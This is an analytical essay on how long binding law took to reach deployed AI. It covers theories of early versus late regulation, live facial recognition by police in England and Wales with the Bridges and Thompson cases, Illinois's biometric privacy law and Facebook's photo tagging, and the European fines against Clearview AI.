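# Deploy first, regulate later: how long binding rules took to reach AI already in use

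## Allowing first and regulating later, and how the delay is measured

Governments can write rules for a new technology before people use it widely, or they can let it spread and write the rules once they see what goes wrong. They have taken the second approach with most forms of artificial intelligence. Police forces scanned crowds with facial recognition, social networks used recommender algorithms to choose and order what each user sees, and millions of people took up chatbots. In most places, this happened before legislators had passed a law for any of these systems. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos and recordings that falsely appear to show a real person, also spread before most places had laws for them.

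Data protection, consumer, equality and human rights law already applied to AI when it was deployed, but there was no law written specifically for AI, with penalties for breaking it. How long the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China took to introduce such law is a factual question, but the answer varies by years depending on which events mark the start and end of the delay. The argument over whether waiting to regulate is a mistake began well before AI.

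### Who has to prove what

Much of that argument concerns the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, the burden falls on whoever wants to introduce something new. *Precautionary Principle Understanding Science in Regulation*, from the Science and Environmental Health Network, adopts a well-known version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under that version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Supporters were reacting to what they saw as the reverse. In a text reproduced by CalEPA (2016), California's environmental agency, they complain that the public has had to prove a substance dangerous while its makers count as innocent until proven guilty, and that chemicals and companies often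 seem to have "more rights than citizens and the environment".

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, calls the opposite default permissionless innovation. He defines it in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* as the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with any problems later. He allows an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and in an interview with Meyer he gave a new drug as an example. He objects to precaution mostly because, he argues, it leaves people with fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. He also thinks it works against safety. In a remark that appears in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says planes, trains and cars were all dangerous at first and became safer only through trial and error, driven by failures.

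Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, give the opposite account of aviation, crediting successive safety rules with making flying safer. In 1959, the odds of a fatal accident for someone boarding an American or Canadian flight were about 1 in 25,000. The odds in the United States and the EU have since fallen to about 1 in 29 million. The paper also cites thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities and led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials.

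The accident figures cannot settle this, because engineers were learning from crashes during the same decades that regulators were tightening the rules. In both examples the rules also followed the harm, which is awkward for the precautionary side. Airliners had flown for decades before Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The two histories are good evidence that strict rules can work, but weaker evidence about what happens when the rules come first.

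In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer also concedes that precaution comes in many versions, some much less rigid than its critics suggest, and that neither side has a definition of technological harm that others share. Few people on either side would allow everything or ban everything. They disagree about whether a product should be released by default when the evidence is thin.

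### Collingridge's dilemma

When a technology is new, there is usually little evidence about its effects. David Collingridge, who worked at Aston University in Birmingham, built a theory on this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he is quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

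Collingridge's own example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, governments in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. According to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, a Royal Commission did study the dangers of motor cars in Britain in 1906, and the chief one it identified was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and whole economies depend on it. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment. Other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around the first technology, so changing it means changing them as well.

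Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless because decision-makers face ignorance, not just risk. They cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate how likely each one is. He therefore asked how to keep technologies easy to control later. Writers often treat his dilemma instead as an argument for regulating early. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer finds in it an implicit call to control technologies while they are young.

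His answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. This favours low fixed costs, several competing options and many small units over a few large ones. Genus and Stirling list the technologies he used as warnings, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle, all slow to build, expensive and dependent on specialised infrastructure. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched.

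Applied to AI law, this advice would favour a police trial with an end date over a national camera network, and a statute with a built-in review over one without. It does not favour either early or late rules.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be urgent enough to justify a less flexible route. The objection seems right, and Croy's repair, that prediction comes in degrees, is useful. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 people had lived with cars for most of a century. By the same logic, a government that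 adopts facial recognition after another country has used it for years cannot claim to know as little as the first did. Economists model this trade-off formally as the value of waiting for information.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the institutions that make law. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, which would remain even if a parliament could pass laws overnight. The best-known wording of the pacing problem comes from Larry Downes's 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, which says that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". According to Thierer, Downes was mostly cheerful about this and saw the gap as room for innovators.

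Most legal scholars who use the term are more concerned. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down while computing and biology have sped up, and that statutes often assume conditions won't change. He gives the example of American air-pollution law, in which Congress tied compliance requirements to a particular ozone standard even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. His remedies, which resemble Collingridge's correctable decisions but apply to the law itself, include compulsory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

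Downes's contrast is more useful as a slogan than as a measurement. Computing power has grown exponentially for long stretches, but that does not mean the harm from a given product does too, or that a faster legislature would have written a better law. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, points out that regulators often wait on purpose, either to avoid stifling something useful or to see whether it survives long enough to need rules. He also describes companies that grow as fast as they can in a legal grey area, so that by the time regulators act, their users have become a lobby, a strategy known as "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. A five-year gap could result from slow lawmaking, deliberate waiting or this strategy, and its length alone does not show which.

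A more basic objection is that the gap may not need filling. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what people fear from AI, and that statutes aimed at one technology tend to entrench the biggest firms and then go out of date. Marchant shares part of this worry. He told ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), that 20-year statutes for a technology nobody understands would "be obsolete in six months", though he wants rules that are more adaptive, whereas Dickinson mostly wants fewer rules. If either is right, a short delay is not automatically a success, because a country can pass a bad law quickly.

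### The 1997 Framework

The permissive default became official policy in the United States on July 1, 1997, when the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The White House called on governments everywhere to take "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach to electronic commerce", with the private sector leading and industry regulating itself wherever appropriate. It was especially wary of rules for particular technologies, because attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". This argument used the pacing problem as a reason to hold back from regulating, twelve years before Downes's book.

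President Clinton directed the heads of departments and agencies to follow the document's principles in any future action on electronic commerce (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). The following year, the United States and Japan endorsed private-sector leadership in a joint statement (White House, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998).

Under the Framework, governments would still prevent fraud and protect privacy and intellectual property. It also conceded that for electronic payments, the market and self-regulation "alone may not fully address all issues". The administration wanted a quick international agreement to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Collingridge made the same argument about the entrenchment of technology.

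People still disagree about how the policy turned out. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps in the current American debate. One credits the hands-off approach of the 1990s with creating the modern internet economy, while the other blames the lack of rules for social media's part in a mental health crisis and the weakening of democracy. The camps judge the same decision by different outcomes, and there is no comparable case of an internet developed under stricter rules.

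### What counts as a delay

Comparing countries fairly requires fixed definitions. The date of *mass deployment* is when a system enters routine use on large numbers of people, not when it is demonstrated in a laboratory or used in a one-off trial. No official register records these dates, so each one is a judgement that needs a stated reason.

*General law* is law that already applied to a technology without naming it, such as data protection law. A *specific binding rule* is a law or regulation written for the technology and backed by sanctions. This definition excludes guidance and company pledges because voluntary programmes often have no public mechanism to ensure that they deliver what they promise. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, a Carnegie Council article in favour of the voluntary approach, reports that this was true of about two-thirds of the voluntary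 AI programmes in a review.

*Rule delay* runs from mass deployment to the day the first specific binding rule applies. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) likewise does not count public statements or early consultations as the end of the delay for robots. He would end it when a regulator opens a formal review, whereas rule delay continues until someone has to obey a rule. A single law can also take effect in stages. Liu notes that the EU's AI Act applies generally from August 2026, but its main requirements for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many laws also give products already on the market extra time to comply, known as a *transitional period*.

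*Enforcement delay* is the time between the day a rule starts to apply and the day a sanction or order under it first takes effect. A fine that a court has suspended during an appeal does not yet count.

An invented case shows how much these choices matter. A company sells software that recognises people by the way they walk. One railway station tries it in January 2015, and by January 2017 most large stations use it every day. In January 2019 a newspaper proves that guards detained the wrong person because of it. Parliament adopts a law in July 2020, which applies to new installations from January 2022 and to existing ones from January 2023. The regulator fines an operator in July 2024, the operator appeals, and the fine takes effect in January 2025.

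| Clock starts at | Law adopted (July 2020) | Law applies (January 2022) | First sanction in effect (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (January 2015) | 5.5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Mass deployment (January 2017) | 3.5 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| First documented harm (January 2019) | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |

The same history can give a delay of 18 months or ten years, depending on which events mark the start and end. A minister defending the government would probably count the 18 months from the newspaper story to the vote in parliament, while a campaigner would count the ten years from the first trial to the date the fine took effect. By the definitions above, the rule delay is five years and the enforcement delay is three. The transitional period gave stations that had the software all along a sixth year. A data protection fine in 2018 would not have shortened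 the rule delay, because data protection is general law, but it would have shown that operators were answerable to someone in the meantime.

Measuring the delay up to the date a law starts to apply may miss some of the law's earlier effects, because companies often start to change their products once it passes. The adoption date is therefore worth recording too.

A *lasting gap* is a harm, practice or legal hole that persists after the specific rule applies. Suppose the invented law covers stations but not shops, and shops are still scanning customers in 2025. The late start may have caused this gap if, by 2020, shopkeepers had invested so much in the software that they lobbied for an exemption, which would be entrenchment of the kind Collingridge described. But parliament may never have meant to cover shops, in which case it would have left them out in 2015 as well. Distinguishing these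 explanations requires evidence of what lawmakers wanted and who resisted them, or a comparison with a place that legislated before shops had bought the software.

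## Police live facial recognition in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition in public since at least 2016, but Parliament has never passed a law written for the technology, which compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist. Police draw their authority to use it from common law powers and from data protection, human rights and equality legislation, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. In November 2026 the government promised a statute specific to the technology.

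### How a deployment works

Officers choose a location and draw up a watchlist of people they want to find. They aim cameras at the street, usually from a van. Software picks out each face in the live video, converts it into biometric data and scores how closely it resembles the faces on the watchlist. If a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the images and decides whether to stop the person. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes the biometric data immediately, as the High Court explained in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

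A lower threshold would find more of the people on the list but would also produce more false alerts. London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 in early 2026, according to its public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). On 6 January its cameras ran for six hours on Ilford High Street with a watchlist of 16,843 people and captured an estimated 18,285 faces. The system produced 12 alerts, all correct. Officers arrested seven people, dealt with two in some other way and took no action over the other three.

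A correct match often ends without an arrest because some people on a watchlist are allowed to be where police find them. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports that police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. They arrested seven, who had breached civil orders or notification requirements.

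Watchlists used to be much shorter. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 800 people in its early trials, according to the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Even the Met's list contains only people the police have chosen to look for. By contrast, the American company Clearview AI built its database by scraping photographs from the web, a practice the EU now bans.

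### From trials to routine use

The Met used the technology only sporadically in the years after 2016. South Wales Police used it more, deploying it about 50 times at public events between May 2017 and April 2019 and scanning an estimated 500,000 faces, but still described this as a pilot.

Use in London has since grown quickly. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests through live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, bringing its total to more than 1,400, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than 1,000 of those arrested had been charged or cautioned. By April 2026 total arrests had passed 2,100, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, so about a third of them came in roughly the last seven months.

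The number of faces scanned per arrest varies a lot by place. The Westminster figures below come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

| Where | Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Met deployments | September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | At least 3,100 |
| Westminster | 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | At least 6,800 |
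| Croydon, fixed cameras | October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |

Results differ again outside London. On 12 December 2025, cameras in Manchester city centre captured 40,766 faces and produced 15 alerts but one arrest, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

The start of 2024 is the most reasonable date for mass deployment of live facial recognition. Lindsay Chiswick, the national police lead for the technology, said in January 2026 that it had taken more than 1,700 offenders off London's streets since then, which is the great majority of all the arrests the Met has made using it. May 2017 is also a defensible date, because the pilot scanned half a million faces, a large number for a trial.

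The Met reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, or 0.0003% of faces scanned, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That percentage is so small partly because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. It is more useful to compare the false alerts with the 962 arrests, which implies that at most about one alert in 100 was false. This is still a low rate, but the log does not record people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

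Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and said any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18. If 30% were, that would happen about one time in 600. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because even unbiased software would produce more false matches for a group with more faces on the list.

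The Metropolitan Police says in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that no one has been arrested because of a false alert. But officers have stopped, questioned and threatened to arrest people who were not on a watchlist, and one of those stops led to a court case.

### Bridges

The first major case came from South Wales. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near two deployments in Cardiff, one on a city-centre street in December 2017 and the other at a defence exhibition in March 2018. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The Divisional Court dismissed his claim in September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

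The most important ground concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law", and the law must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. South Wales Police cited the Data Protection Act 2018, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and its own policies. The judges found that none of these gave clear guidance on where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force's lists had included people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, a description that could fit almost anyone. The court held that the lack of clear guidance left too much to officers' discretion.

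Bridges also won on data protection, because the force had wrongly assumed in its impact assessment that it was not infringing Article 8. His third successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the court noted that there was no clear evidence that it was.

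He lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. They also declined to rule on whether the force had a suitable data protection policy document, since both deployments took place before the 2018 Act took effect.

The court granted a declaration reflecting the points Bridges had won. Because the court's main objection was to missing guidance, a police force could meet it by writing a better policy, without any action by Parliament.

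### Thompson and Carlo

The Met adopted its current policy in September 2024, after a second legal challenge had begun. On 23 February that year, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because the system had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. They asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he showed several identity documents, according to *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, joined Thompson in bringing the challenge.

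The group credits the lawsuit with prompting the new policy, which dropped broad watchlist categories such as victims and the associates of other people on the list. It also says the Met paid Thompson a settlement. He and Carlo argued that the revised policy still gave officers too much discretion, but the High Court unanimously rejected that argument on 21 April 2026.

The policy passed because it had the rules South Wales lacked. It allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess its proportionality, including any chilling effect on protest.

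Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. As the law blog Inforrm explains, the Met divides London into hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top quarter for their local command area count as hotspots. The claimants objected that the policy also lets police draw on "operational experience", but the court took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than an individual officer's hunch.

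The ranking is relative, so even the safest command area in London will always have hotspots. A clear rule can still allow cameras almost everywhere, and Big Brother Watch says the definition allows them across the vast majority of the city. The court refused to admit expert reports on the policy's geographical reach because they did not help it decide whether the policy was lawful.

The claimants accepted that police had the power to use the technology. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. The court therefore did not decide whether scanning on this scale is necessary, or whether the choice of locations discriminates against ethnic minorities. It accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist at two different places, but treated this as a question about how officers applied the policy. It declined to consider permanent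 cameras, calling the issue "speculation".

In a statement in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* on the day of the judgment, Thompson said he would appeal, and the group began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of permission to appeal or of a hearing.

### The Croydon pilot

By the time of the judgment, the Met had finished a six-month pilot of fixed cameras. From October 2025 to March 2026, it ran cameras mounted on street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. It monitored them remotely and switched them on only when officers were present. The cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with a year earlier, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls.

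The arrests are good evidence that fixed cameras can find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras prevent offences. At the Met's advertised rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours of scanning, or little more than 2% of the six months. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports only 24 operations. Removing those suspects, or the fear of being caught, could still have reduced crime at other times, but so could the extra officers who came with the cameras.

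The choice of Croydon also makes the comparison with the previous year less reliable. Police chose it for its high crime and because they had used the technology there before, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Places picked when crime is unusually high tend to improve anyway, and because police had already deployed vans there, the previous year may not show what happens without facial recognition. A better test would compare several similar high streets, randomly choose which ones got cameras, and send the same number of officers to each.

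Even then, the police would need to show that the money could not have achieved more elsewhere. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, makes this point in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, arguing that the Met cannot prove its claim of a greater impact on public safety without publishing the true cost of deployments.

### The promised statute

The government had already decided that it wanted more facial recognition when it opened a consultation on a legal framework on 4 December 2025. In the ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), the government said it wanted "to support its adoption with a clearer legal framework". The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, with a response due within 12 weeks, according to the Home Office's *Law enforcement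 use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025). The response came on 4 November, almost nine months after the consultation closed.

Ministers now promise a law requiring police use of live facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that forces use it only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. This may not restrict forces much, because with nearly 17,000 people on a watchlist, officers could reasonably believe that some of them might be on many of London's busy streets.

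The stronger proposals concern oversight. A new independent regulator would check whether forces comply and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and independent testers would check systems for bias by age, sex and race. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime would get a separate code. The original consultation had focused on law enforcement, and Page (2026) had objected in *Two cameras, two rules* that shoppers face the same cameras in privately run places.

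All of these safeguards are proposals. The government plans to include them in a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 17 November 2026, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, was still waiting for ministers to lay the bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute itself and how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. The police code will take even longer because the government intends to write it in consultation with a regulator that has not yet been set up.

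Spending on police facial recognition is ahead of legislation. The Home Office says it has put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. The Met also planned fixed cameras on Oxford Street for December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November it announced a trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and compare the photos with a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

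The rule delay so far is nearly three years if counted from the start of 2024, or about nine and a half years if counted from May 2017.

### Whether general law was enough

The best evidence that general law worked is that it changed what the police did. Bridges won with human rights, data protection and equality law. The Met's later policy included the limits on places and watchlists that the Court of Appeal had found missing, and the second lawsuit seems to have narrowed those watchlists further. The data protection regulator also sees a continuing role for general law. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomes greater clarity but insists that data protection law "must remain central".

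But the courts were slow and could rule only on the questions that claimants raised. Bridges won more than two and a half years after first encountering the cameras, and the judgment in Thompson's case came over two years after the stop and left necessity undecided. The remedy in both cases also depended on police forces writing their own rules, and Webster says he has seen differences in practice between forces, as one would expect. The Home Office calls the existing requirements a "vast patchwork" in need of clear and consistent laws. General law stopped the police from operating without clear limits, but it did not require Parliament to decide how much scanning the public should accept.

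### Whether the technology is now too entrenched to refuse

Campaigners think that deploying the technology before regulating it has made that decision harder. In *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026), Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said that safeguards should have been in place before the cameras arrived, and that it was "deeply concerning" to reach the point of fixed cameras across London without a law. She wanted the Met to pause. Instead, the government used the Croydon arrests in its case for the technology, and the response to the consultation was about the terms of its use.

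Government support for facial recognition explains this more simply than entrenchment does. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching, and the Home Office reports strong public support for it. A government with those views would probably have allowed it in 2017 as well. Stopping would also be fairly easy for now, since vans can do other work and police can leave a camera on a lamppost switched off. Showing that the technology had become too entrenched to refuse would require finding ministers or police chiefs who wanted to give it up but could not, and there is little sign of any.

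That may change as the equipment spreads. Webster expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, which would make it much harder to remove than a fleet of vans.

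## Face databases in the United States and Europe

Facebook and Clearview AI built collections of faces far larger than the Met's watchlists, using photographs that people had put online for other reasons. Illinois already had a law on face scans when Facebook started identifying people in users' photos. When Clearview became publicly known in 2020, European regulators could act against it only under general data protection law. They have done so repeatedly, with little effect on the company.

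### How a face database works

Clearview's software scrapes public web pages, copying the pictures along with the address of each page. Other software finds the faces in those pictures and converts each into a facial vector, a list of numbers that describes the face's geometry. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the lighting or angle differs. To identify a stranger, a customer uploads a photo. The system calculates the face's vector, finds the closest vectors in the database and shows the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago, notes that a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion.

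Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. A database of that size makes mistakes more likely. Suppose software confuses two different people once in every billion comparisons. Checking one face against the Met's watchlist of 16,843 people would then produce a false match about once in 59,000 searches, but checking it against 60 billion photos would produce about 60 false matches every time. Showing customers only the closest matches helps, but a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who looks just like the person they are looking for.

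### The Illinois Act of 2008

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act unanimously, in a campaign led by the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. It took effect on 3 October 2008. Companies had been testing payment by finger scan in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias in Chicago and elsewhere in the state. In the findings of the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the Illinois General Assembly noted that people can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint, and that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known". Illinois treated this uncertainty as a reason to legislate, unlike the Clinton administration, which had treated uncertainty about the internet as a reason to hold back.

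Before collecting biometric data, the Act requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and to get their written consent. The company cannot sell the data. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The Act excludes photographs but covers a "scan of hand or face geometry", which face recognition software extracts from a photograph.

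Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if higher. It also pays a winning plaintiff's legal costs, and a court can order it to stop. These fixed sums matter because few people could prove that a face scan had cost them money. They also make it worthwhile for lawyers to bring cases on behalf of large groups, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator's budget or priorities.

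### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook made automatic tag suggestions widely available in 2011, which is a reasonable date for mass deployment. The software built a template of a user's face from photos in which the user was tagged, then compared new photos with the templates and suggested names. The Illinois Act had already applied for more than two years, so there was no rule delay.

Facebook launched the feature despite the early law. Illinois users sued in 2015, arguing that the company had never obtained the written consent the Act required. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million. A federal court approved the settlement in 2021 and an appeals court upheld it in March 2022, more than 13 years after the Act took effect. The fixed damages explain why Facebook would pay so much. If a million people had won at the lowest rate, the company would have owed $1 billion. Hamilton lists later settlements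 under the Act of $100 million with Google, $92 million with TikTok and $35 million with Snap.

Passing the law early still mattered because it covered Facebook's conduct from the first day. If Illinois had waited until people complained about photo tagging, it would have had trouble making the company pay for the years before the law existed. The Act also aged better than critics of early regulation would predict. Its findings discuss finger scans in shops and never mention social networks, but the Act covered photo tagging because lawmakers had defined the kind of data they wanted to protect rather than a product.

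The main objection to the Act is that the damages can be far larger than the harm. An employer that scanned a worker's fingerprint every day without the right paperwork could face a claim for every scan. In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person in the same way owes that person damages only once. The change kept the right to sue, which seems to be an important reason the law worked. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and he did not bring a case under it until 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion to settle that case, which was also over Facebook's photo tagging.

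Facebook shut down the system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. The timing suggests that the Illinois case contributed, but regulators and privacy campaigners were also pressuring the company, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

### Meta's return to face recognition

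Meta has since gone back to face recognition for narrower purposes. In 2024 it began testing it to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta also had internal plans for Name Tag, which is much closer to the old feature and would let people wearing Meta's smart glasses identify the people they look at. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, an internal memo described launching in a "dynamic political environment" in which privacy groups would be busy with other issues.

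In June 2026 WIRED found much of the system inside the companion app for the glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had never switched it on. The система would have converted faces captured by the glasses into faceprints and compared them with a database on the wearer's phone. It would also have cropped and stored faces it did not recognise. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, and its spokesman Andy Stone described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

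The Illinois Act would make such a product risky to launch, since nobody can get written consent from every passer-by. Meta might argue that it does not collect or possess faceprints that stay on a customer's phone. That argument might not protect the customer, because the Act's definition of a "private entity" includes individuals.

### Clearview and the European fines

Clearview started in 2017 and operated largely in secret until the New York Times exposed it in January 2020. That month is the best available date for mass deployment, although the company already had customers. Police forces were its main market, but Walmart and Bank of America also used the software, according to noyb.

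The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018. It gives biometric data special protection and covers companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Regulators in four EU countries fined Clearview under the GDPR.

| Country | Year of fine | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | None |
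| France | 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million for continued violations |

The fines total about €100 million, and there are no reports that Clearview has paid any of them. Several regulators also banned its practices, and Austria's regulator found them illegal without imposing a fine. Clearview did not challenge these decisions in court. noyb says the company ignores them and that European authorities have not found a way to enforce them. Clearview is based in New York, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

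Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers in Europe. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using the software. Penalties like this can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from its database.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations a crime, so executives could face prison, especially if they travelled to Europe. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that authorities run cross-border criminal procedures even for stolen bikes. The approach is sensible because managers cannot ignore an arrest as easily as a company can ignore a fine. But prosecutors still have to take up the case, and managers who stay in the United States may be hard to reach.

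### The British appeal

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO lacked jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and national security agencies.

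The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, upholding three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). As the law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) explains, the judges held that Clearview, as a private company, cannot claim an exemption meant for the activities of states, and that it monitors people's behaviour. They compared its database to CCTV, which they considered monitoring from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody watches the footage. Clearview's pictures might show someone drinking, smoking or attending a sporting event, and the company stores them for customers to analyse later.

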